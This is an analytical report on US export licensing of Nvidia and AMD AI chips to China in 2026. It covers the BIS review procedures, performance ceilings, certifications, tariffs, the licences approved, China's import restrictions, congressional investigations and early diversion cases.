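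Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to include the measure in the final package. That version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of 5 December 2026 it is not law, because both houses still have to pass the package and the President to sign it.

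The bill would help the government find diverted chips but would not stop anyone from using them. Foster plans to propose a stricter measure next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to confirm it before connecting. That would revive the argument about kill switches, and Nvidia's use of that term would be close to accurate this time.

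## Applying for a licence and meeting its conditions

Exporters apply for a licence through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and BIS decides the application together with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The procedure is the same for AI chips as for machine tools and chemicals. Since January 2026, however, exporters seeking case-by-case review for chips in the H200's class have also had to make nine certifications, on matters including American supply, the buyer's customers and an independent test of the chips. BIS applies the presumption of denial to applications without them.

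### What the exporter files

Suppose an American company agrees to sell 2,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai at $27,000 each, or $54 million in all. In its application, the American company names the parties and gives the classification, quantity, value, intended use and the order's aggregate TPP, which is 31,664,000. BIS encourages applicants to attach a letter showing how they calculated the TPP. The company must include the purchase order but, in the rules as CustomsMobile reproduces them, the order can be conditional on the licence, so the buyer does not have to commit before BIS decides.

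An application for servers must also include technical specifications, product brochures and the machine's "adjusted peak performance", an older measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. If the server counts as a high-performance computer, the end user in China must sign a security plan for it.

BIS has 14 days to answer a company's request to classify a product and 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion, which is its written view of how the rules apply.

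### Ninety days, not counting the pauses

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* (§ 750.4 of the EAR), the government has 90 calendar days from registration to decide an application or refer it to the President, including time for any disagreement between departments.

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
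| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce appointee | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | Any department that still objects may appeal | 5 to appeal | 90 |

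Each department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial. BIS treats a department that misses its 30-day deadline as having no objection. Most disagreements go first to the Operating Committee, where officials from the four departments discuss the case and the chair decides alone.

If only the Defense Department opposed the Shanghai sale, it could lose three to one at both of the next two levels. Its last appeal would be to President Trump, who announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The department would therefore have little chance of blocking the sale by objecting to the chip itself, but it might succeed by objecting to this buyer.

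The process can take much longer than 90 days because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, while US officials check the buyer in China, and while the US government seeks assurances from the Chinese government. An exporter does not automatically get a licence if the application runs over the limit.

In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, published a survey of its members about licence delays. The opinion article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the companies experiencing long delays said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. This is weak evidence of how easily a Chinese buyer could replace an H200, because the council's members want faster approvals and the survey covered makers of industrial goods as well as technology companies.

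### Approval, denial and return without action

An approved licence is generally valid for four years and usually comes with conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report deliveries. The exporter is responsible for meeting them and must tell the buyer about any that apply to the buyer. If the price of an H200 rises after approval, the company can still ship all 2,000 as long as their total value is no more than 25 percent above the licensed value, but it cannot ship more than that number. BIS can change, suspend or revoke the licence without notice.

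If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant within five days of the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Denial of license applications* (§ 750.6) requires the letter to give the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific reasons. The letter must also describe any changes that would make BIS reconsider, which for the Shanghai order might mean a smaller quantity or the removal of one of the cloud company's customers. The applicant has 20 days to reply. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the applicant within 45 days of the letter that the decision has changed.

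The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal under part 756 of the EAR, *Appeals and Judicial Review*. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, so it is more a request for the agency to reconsider than an independent review.

BIS can also return an application without action, which is neither an approval nor a refusal. It does this when the application is incomplete, when the applicant has not answered its questions, or when the sale needs no licence. The exporter may then ship only if BIS has confirmed that the sale needs no licence.

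### Which review policy applies in December 2026

The four departments judge each application under the review policy for that item, buyer and route.

| Item | Buyer and route | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip below both January ceilings, such as the H200 | User in China or Macau, shipped from the United States with the certifications | Case by case |
| The same chip | User in China or Macau, shipped from another country or transferred within China | Presumption of denial |
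| The same chip | Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Presumption of denial |
| More powerful chip, such as the B200 | Any user in China, or a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | Presumption of denial |
| High-bandwidth memory sold on its own | Factory in China with no Chinese parent | Presumption of approval |
| High-bandwidth memory sold on its own | Chinese-headquartered company | Presumption of denial |
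| Advanced computing items | Overseas data centre that needs a licence because of its Chinese customers | Case by case |
| Advanced computing items | Buyer with no Chinese parent in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Case by case |
| Advanced computing items | Buyer with no Chinese parent in the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval |

The rows on high-bandwidth memory come from eCFR's text of § 742.6 as of June 2026. These rules are lenient toward foreign-owned factories in China, probably because the factories build the memory into other products. A licence application to send a B200 to the same factory would face a presumption of denial, whoever owned the factory.

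Nvidia's H20 is not in the table because it needs a licence only under BIS's letter to Nvidia, and BIS has published no review standard for it.

The November 2026 rule left the January policy in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not list the policy among the changes in the rule's introduction, and A&O Shearman's summary of the position after November still describes case-by-case review for lower-performance items going to China and Macau. The summary also mentions "entities headquartered in such jurisdictions", which could suggest that a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary now gets the same treatment as its parent. But BIS wrote the November rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips abroad and announced no such relaxation, so an exporter should assume that the presumption of denial still applies to such subsidiaries.

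### The two performance ceilings

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed at which the processor exchanges data with its memory chips, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit restricts chips that, like the H20, run trained AI models quickly relative to their computing power.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
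|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 1,936 | 300 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is about a quarter below each ceiling. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP ceiling of 21,000, which BIS appears to have chosen to include it. An MI325X that ran 1 percent faster would exceed that ceiling and face a presumption of denial.

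BIS counts every type of memory in the bandwidth figure, including the graphics memory on gaming cards. It also counts memory that the processor reaches over a link to other equipment, unless the exporter has already included that link in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". Interconnect bandwidth has no ceiling, so a designer might be able to stay under the memory bandwidth limit by placing some of the memory behind such a link, although memory is usually slower when it is further from the processor. BIS would see the interconnect figure in the application and could refuse a licence for a chip designed this way.

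The ceilings are less clear for servers, because a server with eight H200s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, far above the ceiling of 21,000. The most natural reading is that a server qualifies if its chips do, since BIS defines both measures for a single integrated circuit. Baker McKenzie also describes the eligible goods as including "advanced computing hardware such as the Nvidia H200". An exporter with a large order could ask BIS to confirm this reading before filing.

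The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. The conditions in the regulation do not repeat that date but require applicants to report how many chips they have shipped to American customers, so it is uncertain whether a chip launched later in 2026 could qualify. A chip designed only for China could not qualify because of the limit on volume.

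### Half of what American customers have received

Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The regulation sets this limit in terms of aggregate TPP, although BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "aggregate shipments of the product" and Pillsbury describes the limit in similar terms, which suggests a count of units.

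For a single product, the two methods give the same limit. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, their total TPP is 400,000 × 15,832, or about 6.33 billion. The limit is half of that, about 3.17 billion, or 200,000 H200s. If they have received 60,000 MI325Xs, the limit is 30,000 MI325Xs.

Counting by units and counting by TPP give different limits if BIS lets an exporter combine different versions of a product. Nvidia also sells the H200 NVL, a slower version with a TPP of about 13,370. If American customers had bought 100,000 of these, an exporter could sell China 50,000 of the faster H200 under a limit of half by unit count, but only about 42,200 under a limit of half by TPP. BIS will probably not allow the combination, because the limit refers to "the same advanced computing commodities" and identifies them by their specifications. Each version would then have its own limit.

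It is less clear whether the limit applies to each licence or to all exports together. Covington describes it as a limit on the chips exported "under the license". On that reading, if American customers had received 400,000 H200s, two licences, held by one exporter or two, could each cover 200,000 for China, giving China as many as the United States. However, the regulation refers to the TPP "exported to China or Macau" and does not mention an individual licence. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which fits a cumulative limit better. An exporter filing a second application should therefore include everything it has already shipped.

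The American total covers the period from the chip's launch to the date of the application. As American buyers move to newer products, the total for an older chip grows more slowly, and so does the number available to China. A distributor may not know the total and would need the manufacturer's sales figures, which in practice gives Nvidia and AMD considerable influence over who else can apply.

### American customers first

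The exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order, allowing for normal lead times. This promise covers the exporter's whole range of advanced chips. Nvidia would break it, for example, if selling H200s to Shanghai made an American customer wait longer for B200s.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 with closely related processes, so a silicon wafer used to make H200s for China could, in principle, have been used to make B200s for an American data centre. The exporter can still truthfully certify this if the H200s come from existing stock, if the factory has spare capacity, or if a shortage of something other than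 wafers is limiting B200 production.

The certification on factory capacity does not mention memory, though both chips use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory. A memory shortage would still matter under the wider promise, because using memory for Chinese orders could delay American ones.

This condition is difficult to prove because it depends on what a factory would have made without the Chinese order. It also covers products other than the exporter's own. Read literally, it requires Nvidia to certify that TSMC will not take capacity from AMD's American customers, but only TSMC knows how it would divide that capacity. An exporter could ask its manufacturer for a written statement, but the manufacturer also profits from the sale.

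### The buyer, its customers and military use

The exporter must certify that the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use or user. Companies on the Entity List may not take part in the sale, and neither they nor military users may have remote access to the chips. If the buyer is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, that would not make the certification false, because the list uses a different definition, but the exporter would have a strong reason to investigate before signing.

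For each sale, the exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures. The application must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

The law firm Fenwick, in *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), interprets the policy as meant to allow more exports to Chinese cloud companies. These companies also find the conditions hardest to meet. A cloud company may have thousands of Chinese customers to list, and the list could be out of date before BIS reads it, while a Shanghai bank buying H200s for itself may have no outside users to list. The word "intended" may help the exporter, since it covers the customers the cloud company expects to serve when the exporter applies, but BIS has not explained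 how it treats customers who sign up later.

A cloud company's customers must also agree not to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS permits it. Many Chinese AI developers publish their weights, and the condition makes no exception for published models. Read literally, it stops a developer that trains a model on licensed H200s rented in Shanghai from publishing the weights. The condition does not apply to a developer that buys its own H200s and rents none of them out.

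The cloud company and its customers must also keep barred parties from using, even indirectly, "any algorithm trained on" the chips. If a customer trains a chatbot on the H200s and offers it to the public, a researcher at a military institute could open an account. Complying would mean screening the chatbot's users as well as the people renting the chips.

### Testing in the United States and the 25 percent tariff

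Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states. The laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. It must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

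An exporter can apply before the laboratory has finished, as long as it promises to submit the certificate before shipping. The tests have to take place on American soil, and BIS reviews shipments to China from other countries under a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan takes an indirect route:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the H200 and packages it with its memory.
2. The exporter brings the chip into the United States and pays the tariff.
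3. The laboratory tests the shipment.
4. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.
5. The exporter ships the chip to China under its licence.

President Trump imposed the 25 percent tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026. If the customs value of each H200 is $27,000, the duty is $6,750 a chip, or $13.5 million for the Shanghai order. An H200 imported for a data centre in Texas is exempt, because the proclamation excludes imports that help build the American technology supply chain. A chip made and packaged in the United States would not incur the duty either, because it would not be imported.

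Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as using the same performance thresholds as the licensing policy. Covington more precisely calls them "similar, but not identical". The tariff applies to two narrow bands of performance around the H200 and the MI325X, so an L4 could qualify for case-by-case review without incurring the tariff.

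The tariff implements an arrangement Trump announced in December 2025, under which the government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, through a refund called drawback, so the tariff raises money from these sales only if the government withholds the refund. The constitutional objection to the H20 revenue share, that the government may not tax exports, arguably applies here too, because these chips enter the country only to be exported. The government can answer that it collects the duty on arrival, and that the same duty applies to chips that stay in the United States for purposes the proclamation does not exempt.

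### Whether BIS can verify the conditions

In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announced the policy, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. The effectiveness of those conditions depends on whether anyone can check that they are met. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

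BIS can check some of the licence conditions well. Manufacturers keep records of their American sales, so an auditor could recalculate the 50 percent limit. The laboratory can measure a chip directly and, unlike the exporter, has no stake in the sale.

BIS allows the laboratory to test a sample of its choice instead of every chip. If an exporter swapped 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 for more powerful ones, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 40 percent of the time. If the exporter swapped 100, the sample would almost certainly include one. Testing is therefore good protection against large-scale substitution, which would add the most to China's computing power. It is less useful if a chip's limits depend on software that the buyer could later remove, because the laboratory has to confirm only how the chip performs when tested.

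The conditions on military use and remote access are the hardest to verify and the closest to the purpose of the controls. The exporter describes the Shanghai company's screening procedures using information from the company, and BIS reads the description in Washington. A visiting inspector could count the servers but not see who had been using them. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, BIS says that the laboratory tests verify "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only performance figures.

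A defender of the policy can reply that BIS is never certain what happens after an export, and that under the January conditions it learns more about a Chinese cloud company's customers than it would from an ordinary application. BIS can also penalise a company for false answers or refuse its next licence because of them. But these advantages depend on BIS discovering that an answer was false, and its auditors have already found delays in following up failed checks in China.

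### The exporter's risk in certifying

If a certification turns out to be false, the American exporter is the easiest party for the US government to punish. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this "certification risk" in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

The EAR forbid false or misleading statements to BIS, and BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter intended to deceive it. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, which is $108 million for the Shanghai order. For wilful violations, the Export Control Reform Act allows a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

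An exporter's legal risk differs between the certifications. It only has to obtain and pass on a description of its buyer's screening procedures, so it can comply even if those procedures later fail. But it must confirm that the chips are not for a prohibited military purpose, with no qualification such as "to the best of its knowledge", so it could make a false statement even if it honestly believed its buyer. Its file of ownership searches, customer lists and questions to the buyer would help it argue for a lower penalty and show that it had not acted wilfully.

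Some of the facts can also change after the exporter signs. Under the EAR, a statement to BIS remains in effect, and the company must report any material change as soon as it learns of one. If a surge in American orders delayed deliveries four months after the Shanghai licence, the exporter would have to tell BIS and hold back any H200s whose export would add to the delay, even if it had ample stock when it applied and the Shanghai buyer had already paid.

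## What was approved and what was delivered in 2026

BIS does not usually publish its decisions on individual licence applications, so for most of 2026 outsiders relied on leaks and company statements to see how it was applying the January policy. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act lets the committee publish such information when withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

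In records from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, exporters asked to send China 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications. Nvidia received approval for 579,868 chips and AMD for 300,000. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

### The main buyers

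Hindustan Times (2026) breaks down several buyers' approvals by chip maker. Eastland and Ford compare the approvals with the dates when the Pentagon named companies as Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier | On the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD | Yes, since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD | No |
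| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 | 24,780 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia | No, added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not reported | No, added in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not reported | No, added in June 2026 |

These six companies account for about 522,000 of the approved chips. The others went to smaller or less familiar buyers, including cloud companies.

The US terms capped purchases at 75,000 chips per approved company, according to Quartz (2026). Tencent and ByteDance each received twice that by buying from both chip makers, with the AMD orders in the names of subsidiaries. Didi also went over 75,000. The cap therefore seems to have applied separately to each buyer's purchases from each supplier.

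Critics focused on the companies on the Pentagon's list. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for such companies, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports. That figure is correct for the November list, which included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Together they had 272,000 approved chips, or 31 percent. When the licences were approved, only Tencent was listed, and its share was 17 percent. The list does not restrict exports, though licensing officers had some warning of the Pentagon's view of the other three from a version it withdrew in February.

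### What happened to the other 2.6 million

As of 11 May, BIS had not approved 2,564,292 of the chips that exporters had asked to ship. Some of those applications were still pending and BIS had returned others without action, so the figure is not a count of refusals. The approved total may have grown since.

Alibaba's order also distorts the approval rate. The company wanted about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, which accounts for a third of the shortfall. BIS approved about 32 percent of the chips requested by all other customers. Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for. A company that expects a cap has little to lose by asking for far more than it needs, and Chinese customers could also order through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, so some of the same demand may appear in more than one application. The approval rate of one in four is therefore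 a poor guide to how strict BIS was.

### "Low" risk and two empty offices

In the committee's records, every applicant rated the risk of diversion as "low". The applicants were judging their own sales, and because they all gave the same rating, it does not help BIS decide which sales to examine more closely.

BIS cleared two of the companies named in Nvidia's applications, New Matrix and Maginfra, to install H200s in servers for other customers. New York Times reporters who went to their listed addresses found empty offices at both.

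New Matrix was 17 months old in November, when the Times published its findings, which The Business Times carried as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The company's address was an unfinished shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and staff at the park's management agency had no record of it. When BIS approved New Matrix, it was registered at a compound that thousands of other companies also used as an address on paper. Chinese corporate records connect two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology.

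A reporter who visited Maginfra's address in September found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Analysts told the Times they believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List for working with China's military. The two companies share personnel and patents, and both are partly government-owned.

Mast called both of them "fake companies", while his committee's release used the more careful phrase "possible chip-smuggling fronts". An empty office is weak evidence of smuggling. If Maginfra really is an offshoot of Inspur, it could be assembling servers in Inspur's factories. The January conditions bar companies on the Entity List from taking part in a sale, but Maginfra is not listed, and Inspur's listing does not extend to its subsidiaries while the affiliates rule is suspended. The exporter could then have certified truthfully that no listed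 company was involved, even though Inspur's engineers built the servers.

Nvidia told the Times that its sales support American jobs, and BIS said it examines every application carefully, according to The Insider's *NYT*. Neither reply explains how New Matrix passed the review.

The Times found similar ties among buyers. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data centre owned by Range Intelligent Computing, which provides cloud services to a satellite programme run by a provincial defence bureau. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chip maker that supplies the military. An End-User Statement does not have to mention links like these, through owners and landlords. A unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE also received approval, according to Hindustan Times' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show*.

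### Beijing's limits on imports

A US licence lets an exporter ship chips, but the Chinese government decides whether they may enter the mainland. The committee's records list the approved orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi as "not shipped". When Quartz reported in mid-May that the United States had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, no sale had gone through. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

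China had been holding back H200 chips since January, when it reportedly told customs officers not to let them in. Later that month, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang was visiting, it approved purchases of about 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. One source said the conditions on the approval were so restrictive that the customers had not placed orders.

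China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), has to approve each purchase, so a buyer with a US licence and a signed End-User Statement from MOFCOM may still be unable to import its chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in the summer, about 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had received about that many by November.

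Beijing wants its technology companies to depend less on American chips but also wants their AI models to stay competitive. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* finds that Beijing has let a few important model developers buy H200s while otherwise pushing for self-sufficiency. According to CNA, officials told companies in July that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running the models. Beijing's total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had licensed by May.

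Beijing has steered most of the licensed chips towards Hong Kong, where data centres do not have enough power capacity for them. At 10 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, 500,000 chips would need about 625 megawatts. Tom's Hardware puts the total capacity of the city's 47 data centres at about 581 megawatts, and other customers are presumably already using most of it. A new cluster of data centres should relieve the shortage, but it will not open until 2029. Range, the firm with the provincial defence customer, won the contract to build it.

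Prices in mainland China suggest that a lack of demand did not limit deliveries. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese customers about $214,000 for the eight-chip module inside such a server, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

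### Whether the Hong Kong figure fits Nvidia's revenue

CNA reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. This figure can be checked against Nvidia's accounts.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion from sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers. The Hopper generation includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from that chip (Financial Express, 2026). In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. That revenue was smaller than the $107.6 billion recorded in the October quarter, so those H200 sales were below about $1.1 billion.

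The table converts these amounts into chips at $27,000 each, the price Nvidia reportedly set for Chinese customers.

| Measure | Value | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | at most 89,000 |
| Sales in the previous quarter | under $1.1 billion | under 41,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | $16.2 billion | 600,000 |

Nvidia's sales in the two quarters therefore account for no more than about 130,000 H200s. If it had sold all 600,000 for the same total revenue, each would have cost less than $6,000.

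Both figures can be right if Nvidia, or a distributor it has not yet charged, still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so unsold stock would not appear in Nvidia's sales. Consistent with this, the Financial Times reported in the summer that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia may also have recorded some sales made through distributors under other countries. Sales after the quarter ended are unlikely to explain the difference, because Nvidia would have had to sell more than $12 billion of H200s in the few weeks before it announced that it had stopped shipping.

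The reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is also hard to reconcile with the licensing records. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so every H200 there should have left the United States under a licence. But BIS had approved only 579,868 Nvidia chips by 11 May, slightly fewer than the reported stock even without counting the tens of thousands delivered to the mainland. Either BIS approved more after May, or the reported stock is too high. Customs receipts could help settle the question. If all 600,000 chips had entered the United States for testing at a customs value of $27,000 each, importers would have owed about $4 billion in tariffs, enough to show up in the receipts.

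The 600,000 figure should therefore be treated as a rough estimate of chips waiting for buyers who are allowed to import them. Sales figures are a better guide to how much computing power Chinese companies have gained, and they suggest that by late October Chinese customers had bought less than a quarter of the Nvidia chips BIS had approved. AMD has not said how many of its 300,000 it delivered.

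### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of a relationship with a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Nvidia has since confirmed that the halt applies even to chips with US licences.

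Nvidia gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was temporary. Beijing's refusal to admit large shipments would be enough to explain it, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stock that customers could not import. Political pressure is another possible reason, because Congress was already investigating the company and the Commerce Department had announced its remote-access rule the day before. Nvidia also left H200 sales out of its revenue forecast, but it had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. The statement about shipping is therefore much stronger evidence that sales have stopped than the forecast is.

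The halt does not cancel any licences, so Nvidia could resume shipping without a new BIS decision before they expire, unless BIS or Congress revokes them.

### Congress questions Nvidia

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. On 1 December the leaders of Mast's committee and the House Select Committee on China questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared before the same committees the next day, and Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) reports that the House committees released the transcript of Huang's private interview on 4 December.

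Much of the questioning concerned chips that reached China without a licence. On licensed sales, Huang repeated his argument against strict controls but told House members that this "does not mean every sale should be permitted" (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). He told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The January policy already has much the same aim, which it pursues by limiting exports to half of what American customers have received.

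Lawmakers also want to know how the H200 policy came about. In January, Teter told officials writing the export terms that he had met President Trump and said "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker. This shows that the officials were under pressure to finish, but not that they weakened any particular condition. Huang's correspondence may be of limited help to investigators. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he testified that he had regularly deleted messages, including those with the president, and promised to keep them in future.

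The officials who approved the sales have not yet answered most of these questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has an interview with congressional investigators on 17 December, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Mast's committee had asked Kessler to testify in early December, but he had not publicly agreed when the committee released the records. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to chair the committee in January, plans to question Lutnick and others in the new year.

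### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress learned the details of these approvals months after BIS made them. As introduced, Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The procedure copies the one for major arms sales (Newsmax, 2026, *GOP Rift*). If Congress did nothing, the sale could go ahead.

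The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from the White House and Nvidia. According to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*, that version would also revoke existing licences and ban further sales until the administration sent Congress a national security strategy for AI exports. It would exempt trusted American companies that ship chips abroad but keep control of them.

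David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit the president's authority over exports, which is what it is meant to do. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, warned that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China. She was wrong, because the procedure lets Congress block a licence but not grant one.

Congress would struggle to block a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all three. He would probably also veto a resolution against a chip sale he had personally approved. The 30-day notice might matter more, because it would give reporters and congressional staff time to visit an address like New Matrix's before the chips left.

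In July lawmakers moved to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott's agreement on 3 December covered all three measures.

The version in the defence bill may do less about the H200 than the one that Mast's committee passed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China and other countries of concern. BIS already reviews applications for those chips under a presumption of denial, so the ban would mainly prevent the administration from relaxing that policy. A ban limited to Blackwell-class chips would not have stopped any of the 879,868 approvals,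 which were for H200s and MI325Xs. Whether Congress would also get 30 days to review sales of those weaker chips depends on the final text, which negotiators had not released by 5 December.

The package could still change. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, an earlier attempt to tighten the chip rules, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after the White House objected.

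## How controlled chips have been diverted and what exposed it

Chinese buyers were getting advanced chips without a licence well before the first licensed H200s arrived in the summer of 2026. In the largest case US prosecutors have brought, a company in South-East Asia ordered servers and declared that it would use them itself. Until November 2026, a sale to a genuine user in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no licence. BIS therefore did not review such orders, and China's Ministry of Commerce had no End-User Statement to sign. Only the seller had a good chance of noticing a false declaration before the servers shipped.

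### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

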